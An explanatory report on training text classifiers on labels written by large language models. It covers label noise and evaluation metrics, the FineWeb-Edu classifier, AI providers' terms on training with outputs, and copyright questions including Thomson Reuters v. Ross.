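# Training text classifiers on labels written by language models: label noise, bias and copyright

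## How a language model's labels become training data

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam or not spam, abusive or not abusive, or the topics of news articles. Traditionally, people label hundreds or thousands of examples by hand, and a program learns from those labels how to classify new texts. Many teams now have a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, label the examples instead, and train a much smaller program on its labels. This report calls the large model the labelling model and the small one the classifier; machine-learning papers often call them "teacher" and "student". Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) points to uses in healthcare, legal analysis and policy work, where a wrong category can matter a good deal.

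### The procedure

Suppose an online forum wants to flag abusive posts among several million. Its staff begin with a category scheme, or codebook, which defines each category in writing and gives rules for applying it. They have to decide in advance whether "abusive" covers cases such as a post that quotes an insult in order to report it, or two friends swearing at each other. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes a short example from a study of students' learning goals. It defines "goal specificity" and gives rules for scoring it 0, 1 or 2, with a sample answer for each score. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the five assigned articles scores 2.

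The scheme then goes into the prompt, and the labelling model returns a category for each post. Before relying on these categories, the staff label a few hundred posts themselves and compare the results. Their labels are the human reference labels (often called "gold labels"), which are treated as correct when measuring errors, although they contain mistakes too. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, did this for 14 classification tasks from published social science, using GPT-4 as the labelling model and 250 human-labelled texts per task. They read the fifty or so texts on which GPT-4 and the people disagreed, then clarified the prompt. In one task, GPT-4 had marked political speeches as about immigration whenever they mentioned a foreign country, and the revised prompt ruled that out. Pangakis and Wolken advise stopping after one or two rounds,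 because further rewording fits the prompt to those particular 250 texts.

Next the labelling model labels a larger sample, 1,000 texts per task in this case, and the staff train a classifier on the result. A common choice is BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Outside estimates put GPT-4 above 1.7 trillion. BERT turns a post into a list of numbers, and an added final layer turns those numbers into a probability for each category. Training adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

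L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a post, yᵢ is its label, p is the probability that the classifier assigns to that label, and N is the number of posts. A post adds about 0.1 to the sum if its label gets probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if its label gets probability 0.1. Each yᵢ is whatever the labelling model wrote, so training pushes the classifier towards a wrong label as strongly as if it were correct.

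Finally, the staff test the classifier on human-labelled posts that they did not use for the prompt or the training (Pangakis and Wolken used 1,000 per task), then run it on the remaining millions of posts.

### Why not let the large model label everything?

Researchers train classifiers on a language model's labels mostly to save money. Pangakis and Wolken calculated what GPT-4 would cost for a real study of 6.2 million tweets labelled on four dimensions. At 2024 prices, GPT-4 cost one cent per thousand input tokens and three cents per thousand output tokens, a token being roughly three quarters of a word. With ten tweets per call, the study would need 620,000 calls, each with about 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens. The input would cost $6,200 and the output $2,790, for a total of $8,990. Labelling only 1,000 tweets for training would cost about $15 with GPT-4, compared with $124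 for crowdworkers and $187 for trained research assistants. Across their 14 tasks, classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels came close to GPT-4 itself, so they think researchers can avoid paying for GPT-4 to label a whole collection.

The comparison somewhat understates the method's cost because it covers only training labels. The same design used another 1,500 human-labelled texts per task: 250 to check the prompt, 250 to choose the classifier's settings and 1,000 for the final test. At the assistants' rate, those would cost about $280, far more than the model's labels. Fang and colleagues also count the hours spent learning the tools and trying out prompts, and conclude that manual labelling can still be cheaper for a small project.

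Language models are now cheap enough that some teams may prefer to use one to label all of a few million tweets, but for a corpus the size of the web it is still cheaper to train a classifier on a labelled subset. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to find elementary-school material in a corpus of web pages and estimated that labelling the whole corpus with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million. They had a language model label a subset instead and trained two classifiers on it. A very light one ran first, and one fifty times as expensive to run then examined only the roughly 266 million documents that had passed the earlier filters.

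Another reason to train a classifier is stability. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change a cloud model without notice and withdraw old versions. A trained classifier is a file that its owner can keep and rerun.

### Two neighbouring practices

Other uses of language models resemble labelling, and papers often describe them in the same terms. In one, the model writes the text as well as the label. A team might ask for five hundred abusive posts and five hundred harmless ones, then train a classifier on them. This helps when real examples are scarce. Lu and Smith point out that when real examples are plentiful, labelling them is better in theory, because posts written by a model differ from those written by people, which adds another source of error.

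In the other use, researchers treat the model's labels as the result and put them straight into a table or a regression, without training a classifier. Fang and colleagues wrote their guide for this use. Much of their advice on schemes and reference labels also applies to training a classifier, but training adds a second layer of error, because the classifier departs from the labelling model, which itself departs from the correct labels.

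### Counting the errors

Suppose the forum tests its classifier on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive according to the human reference labels.

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 73%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. This rate can look reassuring even though a third of all flags are wrong, because harmless posts far outnumber abusive ones.

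Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is 94%. It is a poor guide when one category is rare, since a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the categories, has a milder form of the same weakness. It is 85% here because the F1 score for "not abusive" is 97%, while the score for the category the forum cares about is only 73%.

A label can be hard, meaning a single category, or soft, meaning a probability for each category, such as 0.6 abusive and 0.4 not abusive. A team can get soft labels from the model's output probabilities or by asking the model several times and counting the answers. If ten posts each have a 0.6 probability of being abusive, converting to hard labels labels all ten abusive, even though only about six are if the probabilities are accurate.

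### Uniform, category-dependent and text-dependent noise

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a training set and the correct ones. Both its amount and its pattern matter. The symbol ε denotes the probability that a label is wrong.

With uniform noise, every post has the same probability ε of being mislabeled. If ε is 6% in a sample of 1,000 posts, 100 of which are abusive, about 6 abusive posts are labeled harmless and about 54 harmless posts are labeled abusive.

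With category-dependent noise, ε depends on the true category. The labelling model might miss 20 of the 100 abusive posts and wrongly flag 40 of the 900 harmless ones, but within each category every post is equally likely to be mislabelled.

With text-dependent noise, ε depends on the post itself. The counts could again be 20 and 40, with all 40 false flags on posts that quote abuse to complain about it.

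Each of these samples has 60 wrong labels and an accuracy of 94%. Precision and recall distinguish the uniform case from the other two. Category-dependent and text-dependent noise produce identical tables of counts, so someone has to read the errors to tell them apart. In training, scattered mistakes partly cancel out because most similar posts carry the right label, but a classifier that sees every quoted insult marked "abusive" will learn to label quoted insults that way. A mistake that recurs on texts of the same kind is a systematic error, and labelling more posts does not average it out.

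Language models make many text-dependent errors, such as the foreign-country mistake in the immigration task. That mistake is an example of the most common error Pangakis and Wolken found GPT-4 making at the prompt-checking stage, which was to put a text in a category because it contained language loosely associated with that category. On a forum, this would probably mean flagging profanity that isn't aimed at anyone. Lu and Smith used much smaller labelling models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters) and found that errors were concentrated in the rarer categories, both in the labels and in the classifiers trained on them.

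### FineWeb-Edu

The best-documented large case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its FineWeb corpus holds 15 trillion tokens of web text for training language models, and the company wanted a subset of educational pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2024) describes how that subset was made.

The labelling model, Meta's open Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored each page from 0 to 5 by adding points one at a time, starting with one for some basic information on educational topics. The prompt asked for a short justification followed by the score. It focused on grade-school and middle-school material because the team did not want the model to favour technical pages such as research paper abstracts. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* dataset card, the smaller Mixtral-8x7B gave higher scores and did not fully keep to the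 scale, and averaging three models' scores produced a worse corpus than using Llama's alone.

Llama scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages. The team trained their classifier on 410,000 of these and kept the other 50,000 for validation. The classifier was simpler than the forum's, because they left an existing text-embedding model unchanged and fitted only a linear layer on top to predict the score. Running it over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The team kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 8% of the original.

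Selecting the educational pages improved test scores. Penedo and colleagues trained one 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The model trained on the educational pages scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, and 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. The other model scored 33% and 46%.

The paper reports an F1 score of 82% for the classifier, but this measures agreement with Llama's scores, not with a human reader's. The figure also appears to be a macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the "educational" and "not educational" categories. A mirrored copy of the model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives the full table of errors for 46,867 held-out pages. Llama gave 4,339 of them a score of 3 or more, and the classifier picked out 2,679 of those, along with 834 that Llama had scored lower. For the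 educational category alone, its precision was therefore 76%, its recall 62% and its F1 68%. Averaging in the much easier "not educational" category raises the F1 to just under 83%. Missing more than a third of the educational pages is tolerable for a corpus builder with trillions of tokens to spare, but probably not for a forum that uses a classifier to find abuse.

The method has spread well beyond this corpus. Hugging Face's account of the project, *FineWeb*, quotes Meta as having used Llama 2 to help build the text-quality classifiers behind Llama 3. NVIDIA's data-curation software offers the original classifier and a version trained on Mixtral 8x22B's labels for the same pages (*classifiers.fineweb edu*). *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) repeats the procedure for German with 500,000 documents and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM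 Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the 2024 prompt, adding only information about the language. Li and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu itself for elementary-school material, so their training text was filtered twice by classifiers trained on model labels.

Training a classifier on a language model's labels carries three risks. The first is that the labels may be wrong, which high agreement between the classifier and the labelling model will not reveal. The second is that the labels may be biased, meaning that their errors or standards disadvantage some groups of people more than others. Results from FineWeb-Edu give some reason to check for this. On a collection of tweets in African American English, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 247 for the model trained on FineWeb and 575 for the one trained on the educational subset. On the collection's "white"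 tweets it rose from 99 to 192, a smaller proportional increase. These figures do not show whether the gap came from Llama's scores, the classifier or the scarcity of tweet-like prose in school material. The third risk is that a team may have no right to use the labels this way, because the labelling model's provider restricts training on its outputs or because someone else holds rights in the texts or the category scheme. In practice, the question of rights comes first, since a team can settle it before paying for any labels.

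## What the provider's terms allow

Companies that sell access to a language model usually let customers own its outputs but limit what they may do with them. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, which covers businesses and developers, OpenAI gives the customer whatever rights it has in the output, "if any", and the customer promises not to use that output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. A team that owns its labels may therefore still be barred from training a classifier on them if the classifier would compete with those products. Whether anyone holds copyright in the labels is a separate question.

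### Five providers' terms

OpenAI has the clearest rule for classifiers. Its ban on competing models has an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them to third parties. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* contains the same exception. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the terms archive ConductAtlas, dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026, so a team should confirm that the text it accepts still contains the exception.

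Personal ChatGPT accounts come under different terms, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Their ban on competing models has no exception for classifiers. They also ban extracting output automatically, so a script that fed thousands of posts through a personal account would break them whatever the labels were for. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain both bans.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. The clause does not mention classifiers. These terms date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have broader wording. Their ban on competing products includes training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". They also prohibit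 access by script unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

Google's rule resembles OpenAI's but lacks the exception. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, developers may not use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* dates the current version to 23 March 2026 and still lists this ban. A spam filter does not obviously compete with a general-purpose language model, so the clause probably does not restrict most classifiers. However, if Gemini uses its optional Google Search feature while labelling, customers may not train on the resulting labels, according to a draft review of AI providers' terms by the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. Leaving that feature off avoids this restriction.

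The same review, from August 2026, also mentions xAI and DeepSeek. Users of xAI's Grok keep ownership of their inputs and outputs. Users of DeepSeek's hosted service also own their outputs, but must check them and mark them as AI-generated if they publish them, which would presumably apply to a published set of labels. These terms don't settle whether users may train on the outputs. The Apache Software Foundation was assessing whether programmers could contribute AI-written code to its projects, and it also cleared OpenAI and Anthropic for that use, even though their customers may not train competing models. Anyone planning to label with Grok or DeepSeek's hosted service would need to check those companies' own terms for a clause on training.

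### Anthropic's help page

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* leaves some doubt about whether customers may train classifiers on Claude's labels. Customers may train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own, and the examples include sentiment analysis tools and content categorization systems. But the prohibited uses include general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation and "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer a model learns to produce, the yᵢ in the cross-entropy formula, so when Claude labels a post "abusive" and a classifier learns from that label, the label is a training target.

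Taken literally, the ban would forbid nearly everything that the permission allows. A team could still have Claude write example posts and have people label them, but that is a roundabout way to build a content categorization system, and Anthropic is unlikely to have had it in mind.

More likely, Anthropic means training a model to reproduce Claude's responses. The item is listed with chatbots and text generators as an example, after a sentence about models that are "competitive with Anthropic's own". The commercial terms support this reading, since they restrict only competing products and models. They also state that the parties' entire understanding consists of the terms and the documents they incorporate, and the help page is not among the documents named.

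There is some evidence for a stricter view. Anthropic's help page begins with an unqualified rule that customers may not use its services to train or develop AI models without written permission. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are part of the contract, also refer to "the prohibition on training in the Agreement", which suggests a ban on all training. But the phrase appears in an exemption for customers who fine-tune a model through Anthropic's own service. Such a model could well compete with Claude, so the exemption would make sense even if the contract banned only competing models.

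The permissive reading is the better one, but a customer would be unwise to rely on the ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, but Anthropic's commercial terms remove that advantage by treating neither side as the drafter. Anthropic can also change a help page at any time. It assigns outputs to the customer "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so a breach could also put ownership of the labels in doubt.

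A careful team would write to Anthropic before labelling anything. The message should describe the categories, explain that the classifier outputs only a category, not generated text, name who will use it, and ask for written approval. The team should keep the reply with dated copies of the terms. If Anthropic doesn't reply, the team can use an openly licensed model instead.

### Open-weight models

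The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so a team can run the model on its own computers under a licence rather than a service contract. Two standard open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, modify and sell the software on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Neither has terms about a model's outputs. The Apache Software Foundation found MIT licences on DeepSeek's R1 and V4-Pro, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and Apache 2.0 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. A team can therefore use these OpenAI and Google models without accepting the restrictions on the companies' hosted services.

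Meta's Llama models come with more conditions. For Llama 2, Code Llama and Llama 4, the foundation lists restrictions on using outputs to improve other models and a requirement that very large businesses get a separate license. How the restrictions apply to a small classifier depends on the license wording for the version used.

Licences also vary within a family of models. DeepSeek released its original V3 under a licence whose restrictions extend to any use of the output, but released the later V3-0324 under the MIT licence. Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache licence, while the family's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship has a custom one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder is licensed only for non-commercial research and evaluation, and anyone who distributes a model trained on its outputs must display "Built with Qwen" or similar wording. The 7-billion-parameter version has neither condition. A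 team therefore has to check the licence for the exact model and size it uses, as well as the host's terms if it rents the model from a hosting company.

### Three projects

The table applies these rules to an in-house spam filter, a moderation classifier that a company sells to others, and a general chatbot.

| Source of the labels | Spam filter | Moderation classifier for sale | General chatbot |
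|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement | Allowed | Outside the exception; barred if it competes with OpenAI | Barred |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Probably allowed | Probably allowed unless it competes with Anthropic | Barred without approval |
| Google, Gemini API | Probably allowed | Barred if it competes with Google's service | Barred |
| Model under MIT or Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

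Selling the moderation classifier takes it outside OpenAI's exception, but that alone does not break the contract, because the underlying ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products. However, OpenAI offers its own moderation tool, so a seller would struggle to argue that the two do not compete. The exception also excludes classifiers that are distributed for free, such as one that a researcher posts online so that others can replicate a study. Anthropic does not distinguish on its help page between tools that customers keep and tools that they sell.

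Training a chatbot on the outputs is a simpler case, though OpenAI does let customers use them to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service. A classifier that selects training text for a chatbot, as a filter like FineWeb-Edu's might, is a harder case. If the team keeps the classifier to itself, OpenAI's exception appears to cover it. But the labels would indirectly help to produce a competing model, and OpenAI could object to that. Llama's restrictions on improving other models raise the same difficulty. A team building such a filter has a particularly good reason to choose a labelling model licensed under MIT or Apache 2.0.

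### Limits on what may be classified

Some terms restrict the labelling task itself, whatever the team does with the labels afterwards. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the usage rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025, grouping each clause under headings such as privacy, misinformation and law enforcement. Anthropic had the most extensive rules, followed by OpenAI. Google's were broad and spread over several documents, which made it hard to tell which applied.

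Several clauses in the providers' terms could prohibit ordinary research projects. Anthropic's customers may not build systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's customers may not classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, predict whether someone will commit a crime from personal traits or profiling alone, or do national-security work without the company's approval. Davidson and colleagues expect these rules to hamper computational social science, which often tries to link what people write to their personality, mood or politics. A psychologist who uses a model to label posts for signs of loneliness could breach the terms by the labelling alone, even without training a classifier.

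They may be reading some clauses too broadly. Judging that a product review is negative is different from inferring how the reviewer feels, and Anthropic names sentiment analysis tools as a permitted use. OpenAI's specific ban on inferring emotions applies to workplaces and schools. But researchers cannot be sure which tasks are allowed, and the rules may change during a funded project. Davidson and colleagues propose that providers add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, expressly permitting genuine research under ethical oversight. Without one, researchers have to check their categories against the provider's usage policy, in addition to checking the clause on competing models.

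### Whether providers can enforce the restrictions

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce these restrictions. They argue that copyright does not protect most model outputs or model weights, so it is unclear what a provider is licensing when it attaches conditions to them. A provider could sue for breach of contract instead, but contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If copyright law leaves material free for anyone to copy, a company arguably cannot prohibit copying through its standard terms.

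American courts disagree about how far preemption goes. Henderson and Lemley think that preemption is even more likely to defeat bans on competition than bans on harmful uses. They also think that federal laws against hacking and breaking copy protection would give providers little help, and that enforcement would often be undesirable because it would deter honest research and restrict competition. When they wrote, providers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction against a user.

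Providers have some good replies. A business customer has agreed to a contract, and a court may well treat a promise not to build a competing model as more than a ban on copying. Preemption is also an American doctrine, and OpenAI and Anthropic both put customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law. A provider might also allege theft of trade secrets, arguing that querying a model on a huge scale extracts the know-how inside it. That claim would be hard to make about a few thousand category labels, especially for Anthropic, whose terms treat outputs as the customer's confidential information.

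A provider can close an account without going to court, and both companies' contracts allow them to suspend a customer who breaks the restrictions. If the customer's products run on the same account, losing access could cost far more than the labels were worth.

Damages are probably a smaller threat. A customer who breaks OpenAI's restrictions may have to pay for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes, but the total generally cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a team that had bought only the $15 of labels in Pangakis and Wolken's estimate would owe at most $15. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might include a deliberate breach. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit the company's claims against a customer to a year's fees, with no exception for training a competitor.

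Both companies can still ask a court to order a customer to stop. Most other disputes go to private arbitration, so customers may wait a long time for a published judgment on whether the bans are valid. Henderson and Lemley's argument might help a team already in a dispute, but it is a poor reason to start a project that the terms forbid.

### The 2026 distillation disputes

In 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of distilling its models on a large scale. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of a double standard. On 1 September the Justice Department intervened in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers have brought against OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use and so needs no permission. Yet Klaassen observes that Washington calls it a "malicious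 attack" when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley similarly criticise the AI companies for training on other people's material and now wanting to stop others from training on theirs.

This argument is hard to answer as a point about fairness, but it does less to settle the law. The publishers' case is about copyright, while AI companies that object to distillation can also rely on terms their users accepted. A court could rule either for or against the AI companies on both questions without contradicting itself.

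These disputes have little direct bearing on someone training a narrow classifier. They concern rival laboratories copying a model's general abilities, whereas a classifier that marks posts as abusive or harmless copies one kind of judgement and cannot generate text. It is more likely that a provider watching for distillation might ask why a labelling job is sending thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic's customers have to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A team that has kept its category scheme and any written permission can answer quickly.

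## Copyright in the texts, the category scheme and the labels

Like the labelling model's provider, the forum members who wrote the posts may object to a classifier. So may whoever wrote the category scheme, if the team took it from a published codebook. Copyright lets authors control the copying of their work, and labelling and training both involve copying because a team downloads the posts, sends them to the labelling model and stores them as training data. But copyright covers only the way an author has expressed something, not the underlying facts or ideas. Anyone may sort posts by how threatening they are, but copying ten pages of someone else's instructions for doing so may infringe copyright.

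The forum probably has permission to copy the posts, because websites' terms usually require members to license their posts to the site. A research group that scrapes the same posts has no such licence and must rely on an exception to copyright.

### Copying texts in the United States

The main American exception is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor they ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for Google Books, because the search tool gave people information about the books without letting them read more than snippets. A classifier's output is similar, because a label marking a post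 as abusive gives information about the post and is no substitute for reading it.

Chatbots are a harder case than classifiers because they can write text that competes with what they learned from, but two federal judges in California ruled largely for the developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training Claude on books "exceedingly transformative", but did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had shown too little evidence of harm, but warned that training would often be illegal if the model could flood the market with competing works. That warning hardly applies to a classifier, which doesn't write text. Pirated copies are still a concern, so a team should be able to show where it got its texts.

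The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a pre-publication report of May 2025. It said non-commercial research or analysis was likely to be fair use if the system could not reproduce the copied works. It also mentioned content moderation as a use whose purpose differs from that of the books and posts in the training data.

The Third Circuit, the only appeals court to have ruled on AI training, rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* in September 2026. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and the Supreme Court has not taken up the question. Ross had used a rival's editorial work to build a competing product, which is very different from what most people do when they classify posts. A team that obtains its texts lawfully and keeps its classifier in-house therefore still has a strong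 fair-use argument.

Publishing the texts alongside the labels is harder to defend under copyright law, because readers could then get the works from the dataset. Many researchers avoid the problem by releasing only the labels and the posts' ID numbers.

### Text and data mining in the European Union

EU law has no general fair-use defence, but the 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for "text and data mining". The term covers automated analysis of digital text to generate information, such as patterns or correlations. Machine labelling clearly fits this definition, and training a classifier probably does too.

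Under Article 3, universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders cannot opt out of this exception or override it by contract. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for any purpose, but rights holders can opt out. For material on the open web, they must do so in an appropriate way, "such as machine-readable means". Research organisations may keep their copies to verify results, whereas anyone relying on Article 4 may keep them only as long as the mining requires.

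It is still unclear what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. In a German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures to check by software whether it matched its caption, which is close to what a labelling model does with a post. The website's terms prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English. A Hamburg trial court suggested in 2024 that such a sentence might be enough, since software can now read it. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled that the sentence was not machine-readable given the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. On that reasoning, a plain-English opt-out could well bind someone who downloads the page today, when any language model can understand it. A company should look for opt-outs in both a site's technical files and its written terms, and keep a dated record of what it found.

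A Munich court held in November 2025 that the exceptions did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could repeat. A classifier that can only output "abusive" or "not abusive" seems unlikely to have this problem. But neither exception permits publishing the texts, so researchers in Europe have the same reason as American ones to release labels without the texts. The UK has only a narrower exception, for non-commercial research.

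### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

The Third Circuit's case is relevant here because Ross's training data were labelled examples. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. Ross was a start-up building a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone can copy. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for training, and Thomson Reuters refused.

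According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Ross then hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, with at least one passage in each of four grades, from "great" (a complete answer to the question) through "good" and "topical" to "irrelevant" (no answer at all). Ross's system learned from these grades which passages to return.

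The memo writers drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes for their questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Westlaw's editors had in effect supplied both the question and the correct answer.

The District of Delaware court's 2025 opinion includes an example of how closely the writers followed the headnotes. The headnote defines originality, for copyright purposes, as meaning that a work "was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity". The memo's question is whether originality means this, in almost the same words. The earlier court opinion underlying both makes the point in a longer sentence, with an aside about copying from other works.

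Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of these headnotes had been copied. Bibas had left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in those 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

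#### Originality

On appeal, the Third Circuit rejected Ross's argument that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to qualify for copyright. American law requires only a minimal "creative spark", and the editors had shown one by choosing which point each headnote would cover, what background to include and how to state it briefly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court stressing that each headnote had to make sense without the opinion. The consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that the court left open whether a headnote that copied a judge's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was an exact copy.

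#### Fair use

Ross's best argument was that it used the headnotes for training and showed users only public court opinions, not the headnotes. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference from Westlaw's use of them. But both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, Ross by building a product with them, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

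The court also rejected a comparison with earlier software cases, in which courts had let programmers copy code when they needed it to make programs work together. The court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying, and Ross did not need the headnotes because its contractors could have written questions directly from the opinions.

The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, because they were published and mostly factual. The amount copied did not favour Ross, even though it had taken well under 0.1% of Westlaw's roughly 28 million headnotes. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had taken more than it needed. The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

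Competition thus counted against Ross twice, as evidence that the two products had the same purpose and as harm to the market. The same court's decision five months earlier in *ASTM v. UpCodes* suggests how much the outcome can depend on such facts. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the court found a website was probably entitled to republish copyrighted building standards word for word after governments had written them into law. The site's purpose was to tell people what the law was, and the standards body had not proved that it was losing its market. Thomson Reuters replied in its *28(j) Letter* (2026) that the opinions in its own case were already free to read, so Ross did not need the headnotes to give people access to the law.

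#### What the court left undecided

The court did not consider whether copyright protects the Key Number System, Westlaw's scheme for indexing opinions by legal topic. Bibas had found the scheme original, and Ross forfeited any challenge to that finding by leaving it out of its appeal briefs. This is unfortunate for anyone training classifiers, because the Key Number System is the part of the case that most resembles a classifier's category scheme.

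Ross's system could only return existing passages, so the ruling is not about generative AI. That limits its value as a precedent about chatbots, but Ross's product is closer to a text classifier than a chatbot is. Some of the 2,243 copyrights may also have expired, an issue Bibas left for trial.

#### Criticism and the petition for rehearing

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, supported Ross. In its response to the ruling, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it accuses the court of getting the "merger" doctrine wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use". Under this doctrine, according to the technology policy blog Project DISCO, copyright does not protect an expression that is inseparable from the idea it expresses. If there are only a few accurate ways to state a point of law, protecting one of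 them comes close to giving its author ownership of the point. Bibas had compared writing a headnote to Michelangelo sculpting marble. Two of Ross's supporters replied that an editor extracts facts from an opinion that a judge has already sculpted.

The objection is serious for short, factual statements but weaker for the 2,243 headnotes. Bibas selected them because their wording differed from that of the opinions, which suggests that each point could be made in more than one way. In its 2025 brief, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025), the Authors Alliance also warned more broadly that Bibas's reasoning could discourage researchers from copying material to extract facts or analyse it. The Third Circuit's emphasis on competition should reassure academic researchers somewhat, but it is less reassuring for companies.

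By contrast, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the court's reasoning also threatens chatbot developers (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The court gave this view some support by treating training as a step towards a product, not as a purpose of its own. However, Ross and Westlaw did the same job, whereas a chatbot has many uses that a given book or article does not serve.

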